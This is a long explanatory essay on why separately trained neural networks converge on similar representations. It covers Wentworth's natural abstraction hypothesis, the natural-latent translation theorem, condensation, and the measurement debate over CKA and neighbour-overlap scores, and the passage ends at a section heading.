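# What convergence between neural networks shows about the need for a theory of natural abstraction

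## What question do the convergence findings raise?

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody specifies how the program should encode a cat, a month or a city. Yet researchers who compare separately trained networks keep finding that the encodings resemble one another, which is known as representational convergence. A small group around the researcher John Wentworth has been working on the theory of natural abstraction, a mathematical theory of why different minds should arrive at the same concepts. If researchers can already see networks converge, it is not obvious what the theory is for. But perhaps nobody should rely on convergence without a theory.

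A simple example comes from *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which compares how two very different models represent the months of the year. The first is a table that assigns a list of numbers to each of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, computed only from counts of which words appear near which others. The second is Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters that predicts the next piece of a text. The researchers gave Gemma the line "The month of the year is January", then the same line for each other month, and recorded the 2,304 numbers at the last position after each of its 26 blocks of computation. For both models, they then found the directions along which the twelve lists of numbers differ most. When plotted along the top two directions, the months form a circle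 in calendar order in both models, with December next to January.

The word table has a single entry for "May" the month and "may" the verb, which pulls the month out of place, so the researchers left May out when they chose the directions for the table. They didn't need to do this for Gemma, because it can use the rest of the sentence to distinguish the two meanings.

A network computes in steps called layers, and the numbers a layer outputs are its activations. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that stands for it. Formally, a representation is a function f that maps each input to a vector in ℝⁿ, with n = 2,304 for a layer of Gemma. An embedding is a representation used as a single vector for a whole item, like a row of the word table. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. Features often correspond to one neuron or one direction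 in the activations, but the month circle needs two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a feature as a function from some set of inputs to a vector of any length. It counts a feature as genuinely multidimensional if no shift or rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two that are never active together.

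### Four meanings of "the same representation"

The word table and Gemma do not represent the months in literally the same way, because the fortieth number in one model does not correspond to the fortieth in the other. Training usually leaves the choice of axes open, since rotating every row of the word table by the same amount leaves its fit to the word counts unchanged. Anyone who claims that two models share a representation therefore has to specify what stays the same under such changes, and the convergence literature contains at least four candidates.

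The circle is an example of shared geometry. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a representation by its kernel, the table of similarities between all pairs of items:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. On an ideal circle of months with radius 1, the similarity of months i and j is cos(2π(i − j)/12). This is about 0.87 for neighbours, 0 for months a quarter of a year apart and −1 for opposite months such as January and July. Every model with such a circle gives the same similarities, however many numbers it uses per word and whichever way the circle is tilted. On this definition, two representations are aligned to the degree that their kernels are similar. The best-known conjecture in the field is the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models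 converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable. It is based largely on comparisons of this kind.

Sameness could also mean that two models give the same answers, but models can represent the months with a similar geometry and still answer questions about them very differently. Engels and colleagues found month circles in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, three language models of very different ability. They then gave each model 144 questions of the form "Four months from January is". Llama got 143 right, Mistral got 125, and GPT-2 got 10, slightly fewer than the 12 expected from naming months at random. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies the reverse question, whether two systems that behave alike must also be alike inside, for transducers, which are abstract machines that turn one stream of symbols into another.

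Knowing that models share a circular representation of the months and answer correctly does not show how they compute the answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months using ordinary base-10 arithmetic rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds six to eight, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. The mechanism it uses for addition has periods such as 2, 5 and 10, with no special role for 12. Engels and colleagues had shown that overwriting a model's position on the circle changes its answer, in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The two results need not conflict, because the circle could represent the starting month while the addition happens by other means. Finding the same representation in two models is therefore only weak evidence that they use the same algorithm.

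A more practical approach is to test whether networks have interchangeable parts. In model stitching, a researcher joins the first k layers of one network to the remaining layers of another and trains only a small connecting layer between them. If the hybrid still works, the second network's layers can evidently use the first network's output, at least after the connecting layer has converted it. Unlike a similarity score, this test requires the information to be in a form that another network can use.

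Finally, two networks might share individual features. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta Neurons", single neurons that respond to the same pattern across a range of vision models. In one respect this is the most demanding of the four notions, but it can be divided further. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied how models represent numbers. Transformers (the design behind most current language models), two other designs for processing sequences (LSTMs and linear RNNs) and plain word embeddings all learn features that repeat with a fixed period, chiefly 2, 5 and 10. But a simple linear classifier can read off a number's remainder after division by the period, for instance whether it is odd or even, from only some of these models. Whether the models share a feature therefore depends on whether "feature" means the periodic signal or a signal that a linear classifier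 can use.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theory starts with the world that the learners are learning about. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) illustrates the idea with a gear. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation, because the other details of the atoms don't affect the next part of the machine. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that, for most of the world, a small summary of a system contains nearly all the information that matters far away from it, and that most capable learners, including humans, end up using the same summaries.

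Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims: that such summaries exist, that they are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of learners converge on them. Two years later, in *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) divided it in a way that is more useful for judging evidence. They assume that the world allows good summaries, and they separate two further claims that people tend to conflate, one about what learners do and one about mathematics.

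The claim about learners, which they call universality, has four parts:

- Most learners draw on subsets of one fairly small stock of information. One may track a gear's speed of rotation, another its mass or its temperature. None tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it.
- The stock comes in roughly discrete pieces. Speed of rotation ω and temperature T are natural abstractions of a gear. A blend aω + bT, for arbitrary numbers a and b, is not, although it holds information from both. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow some blurring at the edges, provided that the concepts do not shade into one another.
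- General learners can acquire abstractions that they currently lack. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick one up from very few examples. If this holds generally, the concepts of a future AI should not be fundamentally alien to people, though some may be too detailed for a human brain.
- Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of learners that use natural abstractions. It does not follow that humans already use all of them.

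The mathematical claim is that natural abstractions are functions of information that the world stores redundantly. The gear's speed of rotation is stored this way, because one can work it out from any small patch, given the average velocity of the atoms there and the patch's distance from the axis, whereas the velocity of a single atom is recorded nowhere else. Objects called natural latents are a recent attempt to make the claim exact. Not every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction, however. The blend aω + bT is such a function but not a natural abstraction. Someone could accept universality and still think this mathematics is wrong, and Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident of the specific formal definitions than of most of the other claims.

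A result like the month circle bears on only a small part of the hypothesis. It modestly supports the claim that learners draw on the same stock of information, but it does not test whether that information is redundant in the required sense. Shared geometry by itself also cannot show that concepts come in discrete pieces. For example, one model might track ω and T along two separate axes, while a second model's axes are both blends, obtained by rotating the first pair through 30 degrees. The rotation preserves all inner products, so the two kernels are identical and the models count as perfectly aligned, although only the first has the concepts that are natural under the hypothesis. One has to look for individual features to tell the models apart.

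Whether universality is true affects what AI researchers should work on. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that if humans and AI systems share abstractions, then AI systems contain fairly simple internal counterparts of many human concepts. This would help researchers interpret a network's internals or aim a system at something people value. If universality is false, more effort should go into making AI systems use human concepts. Interpreting a system and aiming it both depend on concepts being easy to translate from one mind to another, which a high similarity score does not establish.

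### Redundant, more urgent or better motivated

The convergence findings could change the case for the theory in three ways.

The convergence findings make a theory of natural abstraction redundant if measurement can do the theory's job. The suspicion that it can is old. Wentworth began the project because he thought the tools for testing the hypothesis did not exist and theory was the way to build them. Almost two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner remarked that major tests had still not appeared, while researchers who simply looked inside networks were already making progress on universality. But Wentworth wanted a kind of thermometer for abstractions, an algorithm that takes an environment and returns the abstractions in it. A similarity score takes two models and returns how alike they are, and two models can be alike because of the world or because of how people trained them. A long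 list of converging models is therefore not enough to show that the theory is redundant. That would take measurements that agree across methods and correctly predict which concepts a new system will share, together with ordinary explanations that cover the known cases. Karkada and colleagues offer one such explanation for why models represent the months in a circle: how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the circle follows from that.

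A theory of natural abstraction becomes more urgent if people rely on convergence more than their understanding of it justifies. Showing this requires evidence that people build on the assumption that concepts carry over between models, or between models and humans, in settings where a failure would do damage. It also requires evidence of failures that current measurements do not predict, such as models that match in geometry but differ in a way that matters for the application. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is no consensus yet on what the representations are converging to, and holds that deliberately steering models towards that target would require a formal framework. However, the framework it calls for comes from learning theory, and the urgency justifies work on natural abstraction only if a theory of that kind could fill the gap.

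The theory is merely *better motivated* if the findings raise the odds that it has a real subject and do nothing else for it. By Bayes' rule, evidence E multiplies the odds of a hypothesis H by

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that convergence had a 90% chance of occurring if natural abstractions exist and a 60% chance if they do not, since similar training data and designs would often produce it anyway. Observing convergence would then multiply the odds that natural abstractions exist by 1.5, which is weak evidence. For the month circle, the factor must be close to 1. Both models learned from text by people who share a calendar, and they would very likely have learned the circle whether or not months are a natural way to divide the year. The factor would be higher for convergence between learners that share neither data nor design, because that would be harder to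 explain without natural abstractions.

These conclusions can differ between parts of the theory. Measurement might settle whether learners share a body of information without helping to settle whether concepts are discrete or what mathematical form they take.

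## What does the theory of natural abstraction guarantee?

The theory's central result so far is a theorem about when one agent can translate a concept into another agent's terms. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world and still have completely different internal structures. Agreement about predictions therefore doesn't guarantee agreement about concepts, and the theorem identifies an extra condition under which it does.

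### Two agents who make the same predictions

Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas. Each model contains a latent variable, which the agent does not observe but uses to explain X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable, L_A, and Bob's, L_B, need not be alike.

Alice and Bob must give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about anything else. They must also divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Finally, each agent's latent variable has to account for all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. This last condition is mediation. For any number of observables it reads

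P(X | L) = ∏ⱼ P(Xⱼ | L)

so the observables are independent of one another once the agent knows L. Repeated rolls of a die with an unknown bias are the standard example. Early rolls help to predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the next roll from the previous ones.

The second condition is redundancy, which requires that each observable on its own is enough to recover the latent variable. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, with a fair coin toss counting as one bit. Redundancy then means that

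H(L | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for every j

where ε is a small error, or zero in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a photograph of a bicycle divided into small patches. If every patch shows some of the paintwork, any one of them reveals the colour of the bicycle.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of two chunks far enough apart are roughly independent given the temperature.

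A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. X₁ is a mediator between X₁ and X₂, because once Alice knows X₁ she cannot learn anything more about X₂ from it, but usually nobody can recover all of X₁ from X₂. Anyone can recover a constant, such as the number 7, from any observation, but knowing it explains nothing about how the observations are related.

### Why the guarantee holds

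The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent variable. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant latent variable over the same observables, X₁ and X₂. M must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Since R can be worked out from either one alone, that shared information includes R, so M determines R.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, in a form that allows for errors. With two observables, the same bound also follows from a short calculation. Let ε_red be the redundancy error of R, and let ε_med be the mediation error of M, which is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once M is known. Now suppose that someone knows M and wants to know R:

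- Learning X₁ as well would settle R to within ε_red bits. The uncertainty about R given M is therefore at most ε_red plus whatever X₁ would add to M as evidence about R.
- What X₁ adds about R cannot exceed what it adds about X₂ and R together. It adds at most ε_med about X₂. Once X₂ is known too, at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R remain for X₁ to remove.

Adding these up gives

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

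Translation follows from the theorem. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's determines Alice's, whatever else it contains. A natural latent is the smallest mediator in the sense that every other mediator contains at least the same information. By the same theorem, it is also the largest redundant latent variable, because it is itself a mediator and so determines every other redundant one.

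The theory guarantees that Bob can reconstruct Alice's latent variable from his own, but not that Alice can reconstruct Bob's, which may contain a great deal that hers does not. If both latent variables are natural, however, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept up to relabelling.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice has no other way of getting this guarantee. She doesn't know which mediator Bob uses, and he might simply use X₁, or X₂. If her latent variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is just the redundancy condition. (This half of the theorem needs the assumption that Alice's latent variable is a mediator. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which translates into any model because it contains no information.)

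This makes natural latents necessary for guaranteeing agreement with every possible Bob, but not for agreeing with a particular one. Two agents with the same upbringing could share any number of concepts that fail the redundancy condition, so a shared concept is not necessarily a natural latent.

### A hidden bit and two instruments

A small example shows how much the bound guarantees. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit B to 0 or 1. Two instruments read B nine times each, and each reading has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Let X₁ be the first instrument's nine readings and X₂ the second's. Alice explains the readings with B itself.

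Her latent variable satisfies mediation exactly, because the errors are independent once she knows the bit. For redundancy, one has to ask how well a single instrument identifies the bit. Before any readings there is one full bit of uncertainty. One reading reduces this to

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

which is still a lot. With nine readings, a majority vote is wrong only about once in 1,100 times, and this caps the remaining uncertainty at about 0.01 bits. (The exact figure is about 0.005, because a vote of nine to nil is more reliable than a vote of five to four.)

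Bob may use any latent variable he likes, provided that it makes the two instruments independent. If it does so exactly, ε_med is zero and the bound gives

H(B | L_B) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 bits

Bob's latent variable must therefore almost completely determine Alice's bit. Someone who knew the variable's value could guess the bit correctly at least about 99% of the time. If Bob's latent variable left 0.05 bits of dependence between the instruments, the limit would rise to 0.07 bits.

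Suppose Bob has never thought of a hidden bit and only tallies how many of the first instrument's nine readings were 1. The tally is a mediator because, once it is known, the order of the readings gives no further information about the second instrument. Alice can translate the tally into her bit by treating five or more as 1 and anything lower as 0. But Bob cannot recover his tally from her bit, which leaves about 1.8 bits of uncertainty about the tally.

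If each instrument took only one reading, the bound would be 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because someone who knew nothing would have one bit of uncertainty. Treating all eighteen readings as separate observables would also bring back the error of 0.47 bits for each. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping observations, such as by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

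Even nine readings do not give an *exact* natural latent. That requires a fact that X₁ and X₂ each reveal with certainty, and given which they are independent. Here every combination of readings is possible, if sometimes very unlikely, so neither instrument ever reveals anything about the other with certainty. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the interesting cases are usually approximate, and that some distributions have no natural latent even approximately. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on how well it holds when its conditions are only approximately met.

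### Two weak points

The bound above allows for errors in mediation and in redundancy. The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is harder to relax. The two authors accept that the theorems do not always hold when the agents' predictions agree only approximately.

A small disagreement about rare cases can break the translation, because rare cases can hold a lot of information. Suppose Alice and Bob both expect two observables to be blank in 999 cases out of 1,000. In the remaining case, Alice expects both to show the same random string of 10,000 bits, while Bob expects two independent random strings. Alice's natural latent is the shared content, blank or otherwise. Bob's only needs to indicate whether the rare case has occurred. His latent therefore leaves an average of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 bits of Alice's latent undetermined.

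This matters for any application to real systems, because two separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. It matters even more for a person and a much more capable AI, because we would expect the AI to predict better. A version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, tolerates approximate agreement. That helps with the mathematics, but no real learner can carry out Solomonoff induction.

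The other weak point is the definition of redundancy, which allows little noise. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The bias is a perfect mediator between the two batches. But nobody can recover its exact value from 1,000 flips, which give an estimate accurate only to within about 0.03 when the coin is close to fair, so the bias fails the condition that H(L | Xⱼ) is small. One can usually tell from either batch whether the coin favours heads or tails. The average uncertainty about the first batch's majority, given the second batch, is 0.058 bits, so the theorem implies that the bias determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits.

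A looser definition fits the bias better. A *stochastic* natural latent does not have to be recoverable from each observable, as long as, given one observable, the other adds almost no information about the latent variable. The translation theorem requires the strict kind, which is called deterministic. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error, and they offered a reward for a proof. One comment on that post gives the intuition that a deterministic latent could be made by keeping the leading digits of the latent variable, which the observables agree on, and dropping the later ones, which are mostly noise.

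In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Two researchers who had planned to try for the reward worked through the proof instead, and after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step, as Alfred and Jeremy recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it, but a year later they announced a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026).

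So the conjecture is no longer simply open, but the new proof is only about two months old, and the first proof also looked sound to its authors. A commenter on the new proof argues that a stronger version of the result would be false. If the deterministic latent variable must mediate exactly as well as the stochastic one, its redundancy error can be larger by any factor. In the commenter's examples, though, the factor becomes finite if the deterministic variable is allowed to mediate slightly worse, so the objection rules out only the strictest version.

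The translation theorem still holds, because it was always about deterministic natural latents, but the conjecture affects how widely it applies. If the new proof holds up, anyone who finds a stochastic natural latent will know that there is a translatable concept close to it.

### The theorem is not the hypothesis

If a natural latent exists over some part of the world, and two agents predict that part equally well using mediators, then the theorem guarantees that the concept translates between them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about what the world and its learners are actually like, so one could accept the proof and still reject the hypothesis.

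The hypothesis requires at least two claims beyond the theorem. One is that natural latents are common, and that they include things like trees and pencils as well as the temperatures of gases. Wentworth and Lorell offer some reasons to expect them in particular kinds of system. For example, if a property of a system stays fixed while everything else gets scrambled over time, that property should be an approximate natural latent between the system's earlier and later states. This covers a good deal of physics. But the argument is informal and applies to one type of case, and Wentworth and Lorell don't survey how often real data satisfy the conditions.

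The other claim is that learners use natural latents when they exist. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this from the two extremal properties. A system that must compress the information it uses for prediction should tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that has to work even when individual inputs are unreliable should tend to track whatever is redundant across them. Natural latents fit both descriptions. I think this is plausible as a sketch, but they present it as what one should "intuitively expect", and neither step is a theorem about neural networks or training.

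Even when both claims hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It does not determine how a network encodes the concept or how hard the translation is to compute.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a similar aim but covers a whole system of concepts at once. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it as a filing problem. A clerk at an information desk keeps notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The best filing system keeps the pile of fetched notebooks small for every possible set of questions.

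*Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a simple example. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two options from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes two bits per word. Answering a question about the first two words then means reading four bits, although the words contain only three bits of information between them, because the topic is stored with each word. If the topic has its own notebook, tagged with all three words, answering any question means reading exactly as many bits as the answer contains. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation.

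The topic in this example is also an exact natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent given it. The two theories give different results when groups of observations share different things. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) considers 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, arranged in two groups. No single natural latent covers all 36 points. It would have to include the centre of every cluster to make the points independent, but a point in one cluster reveals little about the centre of another. Condensation gives each cluster centre, each group centre and the clusters' common shape a separate latent variable, tagged with the points it concerns.

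Eisenstat's agreement theorem covers more cases than the agreement result for natural latents, but guarantees less. If two agents both condense the same data perfectly, they agree on the total information stored at any given set of tags and all larger sets containing it, combined. They may still divide that information differently between the levels. Agreement between two natural latents is the special case with only one shared level, so the division cannot differ.

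When condensation is imperfect, the match between two agents' latent variables can be looser still. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) discusses a random walk, a path that moves up or down by chance at each step. Two agents can summarise the path by recording its position at different moments. He expects a few of one agent's latent variables to roughly determine each of the other's, without a one-to-one correspondence.

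Condensation also has the existence problem, because some data cannot be condensed well even approximately. Eisenstat's examples involve sums of dice rolls, and he says he would like less artificial ones. The experiments in *Elementary Condensation* use the filing cost to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, including GPT-2, but they do not test whether two good condensations of the same data agree.

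## How similar are the representations of different models?

The theorem about natural latents leaves open how much real networks have in common. Researchers measure this by giving the same inputs to separately trained networks and scoring how similar the resulting representations are. The answer depends on which similarity score they use, how many inputs they test, and what score they would expect from two unrelated networks. Researchers have disagreed about all three in papers published since 2024.

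### Two similarity scores

Huh and colleagues rely mainly on nearest-neighbour overlap. Take a collection of n items and represent each of them in two models, A and B. For item i, let N_A(i) be the k items closest to it in model A, and N_B(i) the k items closest to it in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The neighbour-overlap score is 1 if every item has the same nearest neighbours in both models and 0 if no item has any neighbour in common. Two unrelated models score slightly above 0 by chance. If we count the k nearest neighbours of each of n items, any given neighbour in model A has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in model B. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

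Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the two models' kernels, their full tables of similarities between items. One first centres each table, which amounts to shifting a model's vectors so that they average zero. If K̄ and L̄ are the centred tables of the two models, then

CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of the overall scale of their entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. When each model represents an item by a single number, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two lists of numbers.

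A toy example shows how much the two scores can differ. Suppose model A places twelve items on a line. Of the four animals, the cat is at 0, the lion at 1, the dog at 3 and the wolf at 4. Four vehicles are at 100, 101, 103 and 104, and four fruits are at 200, 201, 203 and 204. Model B has the same three groups in the same places but swaps the middle two items in each, so the cat is next to the dog and the lion is next to the wolf. In effect, A pairs the animals by family and B by tameness.

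The overlap between A and B is 0 with k = 1, because no item has the same nearest neighbour in both. It is 1 with k = 3, because the three items nearest to any animal are the other three animals. CKA is above 0.99, because the distances between groups are much larger than those within them. A third model, C, keeps A's order within each group but swaps the positions of the vehicles and the fruits. The overlap between A and C is 1 for any k up to 3, but CKA is only 0.25.

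### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. They also tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model did at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. The models that solved the most tasks had similar representations, while the weak models differed from one another as well as from the strong ones. But many of the 78 were small networks trained on synthetic images, so the weak models had probably also learned from more unusual data, which could explain some of the difference.

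The better-known experiment compares vision models with language models. Because these take different inputs, the researchers used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. They treated each image and its caption as one item, giving the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision models had been trained to classify images, some to fill in hidden patches, and some (CLIP) to match images with text. The DINOv2 models had learned from images without labels. For each pair of models, the researchers computed the ten-neighbour overlap between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

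The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also overlapped more with language models. CLIP models overlapped most, as expected, since they had trained on text, and their overlap fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

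The highest score between an image model and a text model was only 0.16. This is about 16 times the chance level, but it means that the two models share, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

They also report that they first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They switched to comparing neighbours because they considered CKA too strict, since it may not matter exactly how dissimilar an orange and Bill Gates are in a model's representation. That argument is reasonable, but the headline result still used a score chosen after another had shown little, which makes later tests with other scores especially important.

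### How much similarity does chance produce?

A model's size can raise its similarity score with another model even if the two have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

One involves width, the number of activations in a layer. Suppose that two models give every item a random vector with thousands of entries. In so many dimensions random vectors are almost perpendicular, so each item is similar to itself and to hardly anything else. Both tables of similarities then have large entries on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, and CKA is high although the models are unrelated. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA that results from matching the items of the two models at random:

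√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

D is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its representations spread out. With 1,024 items and an effective dimension of 500 in both models, the chance level is 500/1,023, or about 0.49. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of the models' width.

The other problem is depth. If one network has 32 layers and the other 24, there are 768 pairs of layers to compare. The highest of 768 scores will be higher than a typical one by chance alone, and this effect grows with the number of layers.

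To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues calibrate each score against shuffled data. They give each image a random caption from the collection, repeat the entire comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and record the result. After many such shuffles they have a threshold c that unrelated data exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated version of an observed score s is

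max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c))

so a perfect score is still 1, and any score that does not exceed the threshold becomes 0.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 captioned images and the same families of models as Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86. Calibration reduced it to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. (A correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how steep, so the 0.86 is compatible with the weak CKA trend that Huh and colleagues saw.)

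Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to items very close together, and after calibration it showed no alignment. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They propose replacing the Platonic representation hypothesis with a weaker one, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, on which networks converge only to shared neighbourhoods. A comparison of language models with video models gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, and neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability only for the two largest video models.

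Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. The threshold c depends on the highest score found anywhere in the shuffled comparison, which tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension. The models may match best at other layers, where the chance level is much lower. If larger models contain layers with a very high chance level, calibration lowers their score because of layers that did not produce it.

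In an invented example, a small language model has a best CKA of 0.50 with some vision model and a threshold of 0.20, so its calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35, so its calibrated score is 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31. Calibration reverses their ranking, although the representations have not changed.

Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in the first LLaMA family, where calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict the drop from each model's features separately, so it is not evidence about how similar the models are. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that whether overall geometry converges remains an open question.

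Despite this objection, shuffling is still a sound way to test whether a given pair of models is more similar than chance, because the shuffled data go through the same search for the best layers. The objection applies when we compare the calibrated scores of models with different thresholds. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers, which is a good reason to trust its trend more. But the reply appeared only in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it.

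### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Neighbour overlap depends on nearby items, while CKA depends on the whole collection. Overlap also depends only on which items are close, while CKA depends on the actual similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues did not separate these two differences, and that the second is the one that matters.

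To separate them, You et al. used a score that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. It is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items together. For 1,024 items, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance after calibration, and more capable models generally scored higher. They conclude that relations between items converge across the whole collection as well as within neighbourhoods.

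This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tree score is not independent of neighbour overlap. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. There were more of the remaining shared links than chance would produce, but no trend with model size was established. As this would suggest, the tree score and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

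You and colleagues then tested distances. They rescaled the distances in each model and gave each shared neighbour a weight that shrinks as the two models' distances, d_A and d_B, differ:

exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

The number τ sets the tolerance. At τ = 1, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight by about 9%. At τ = 0.01, the same difference reduces it to less than one ten-thousandth. When τ was set to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, neighbour overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value. The tree score fell by almost the same proportions, and repeating the test with video and text gave the same pattern.

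Much of the fall to 6% comes from the strictness of the test. If we ignore the calibration and the choice of layers, all three percentages are close to what we would get if shared neighbours' distances differed by about 17% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. Whether 17% counts as disagreement depends on how the representations will be used. You and colleagues accept that some fall is built into the test, but they put more weight on the finding that the advantage of larger models shrinks as the tolerance tightens. This suggests that scale improves agreement about neighbours more than agreement about distances.

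Even large differences in distance need not mean that two models organise the items differently. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealised pair of contrastive learners, systems that learn to tell items that occur together from items that do not. The two learners have different training objectives but learn the same underlying relation. With enough data, they agree on the order of all the distances. If D is a squared distance in the first learner, however, the corresponding squared distance in the second is

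2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

where t is a setting of the training procedure. For t = 0.1, squared distances of 1 and 4 in the first learner become 1.99 and 2.00 in the second, so everything far away ends up at nearly the same distance. CKA between the two stays below 1 however much data they receive, although they would rank any list of items by distance in exactly the same way. Real networks are more complicated, and experiments on trained networks contradicted several predictions of the paper's idealised models. But the example shows that a low CKA is weak evidence against a shared organisation.

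### Larger collections of images

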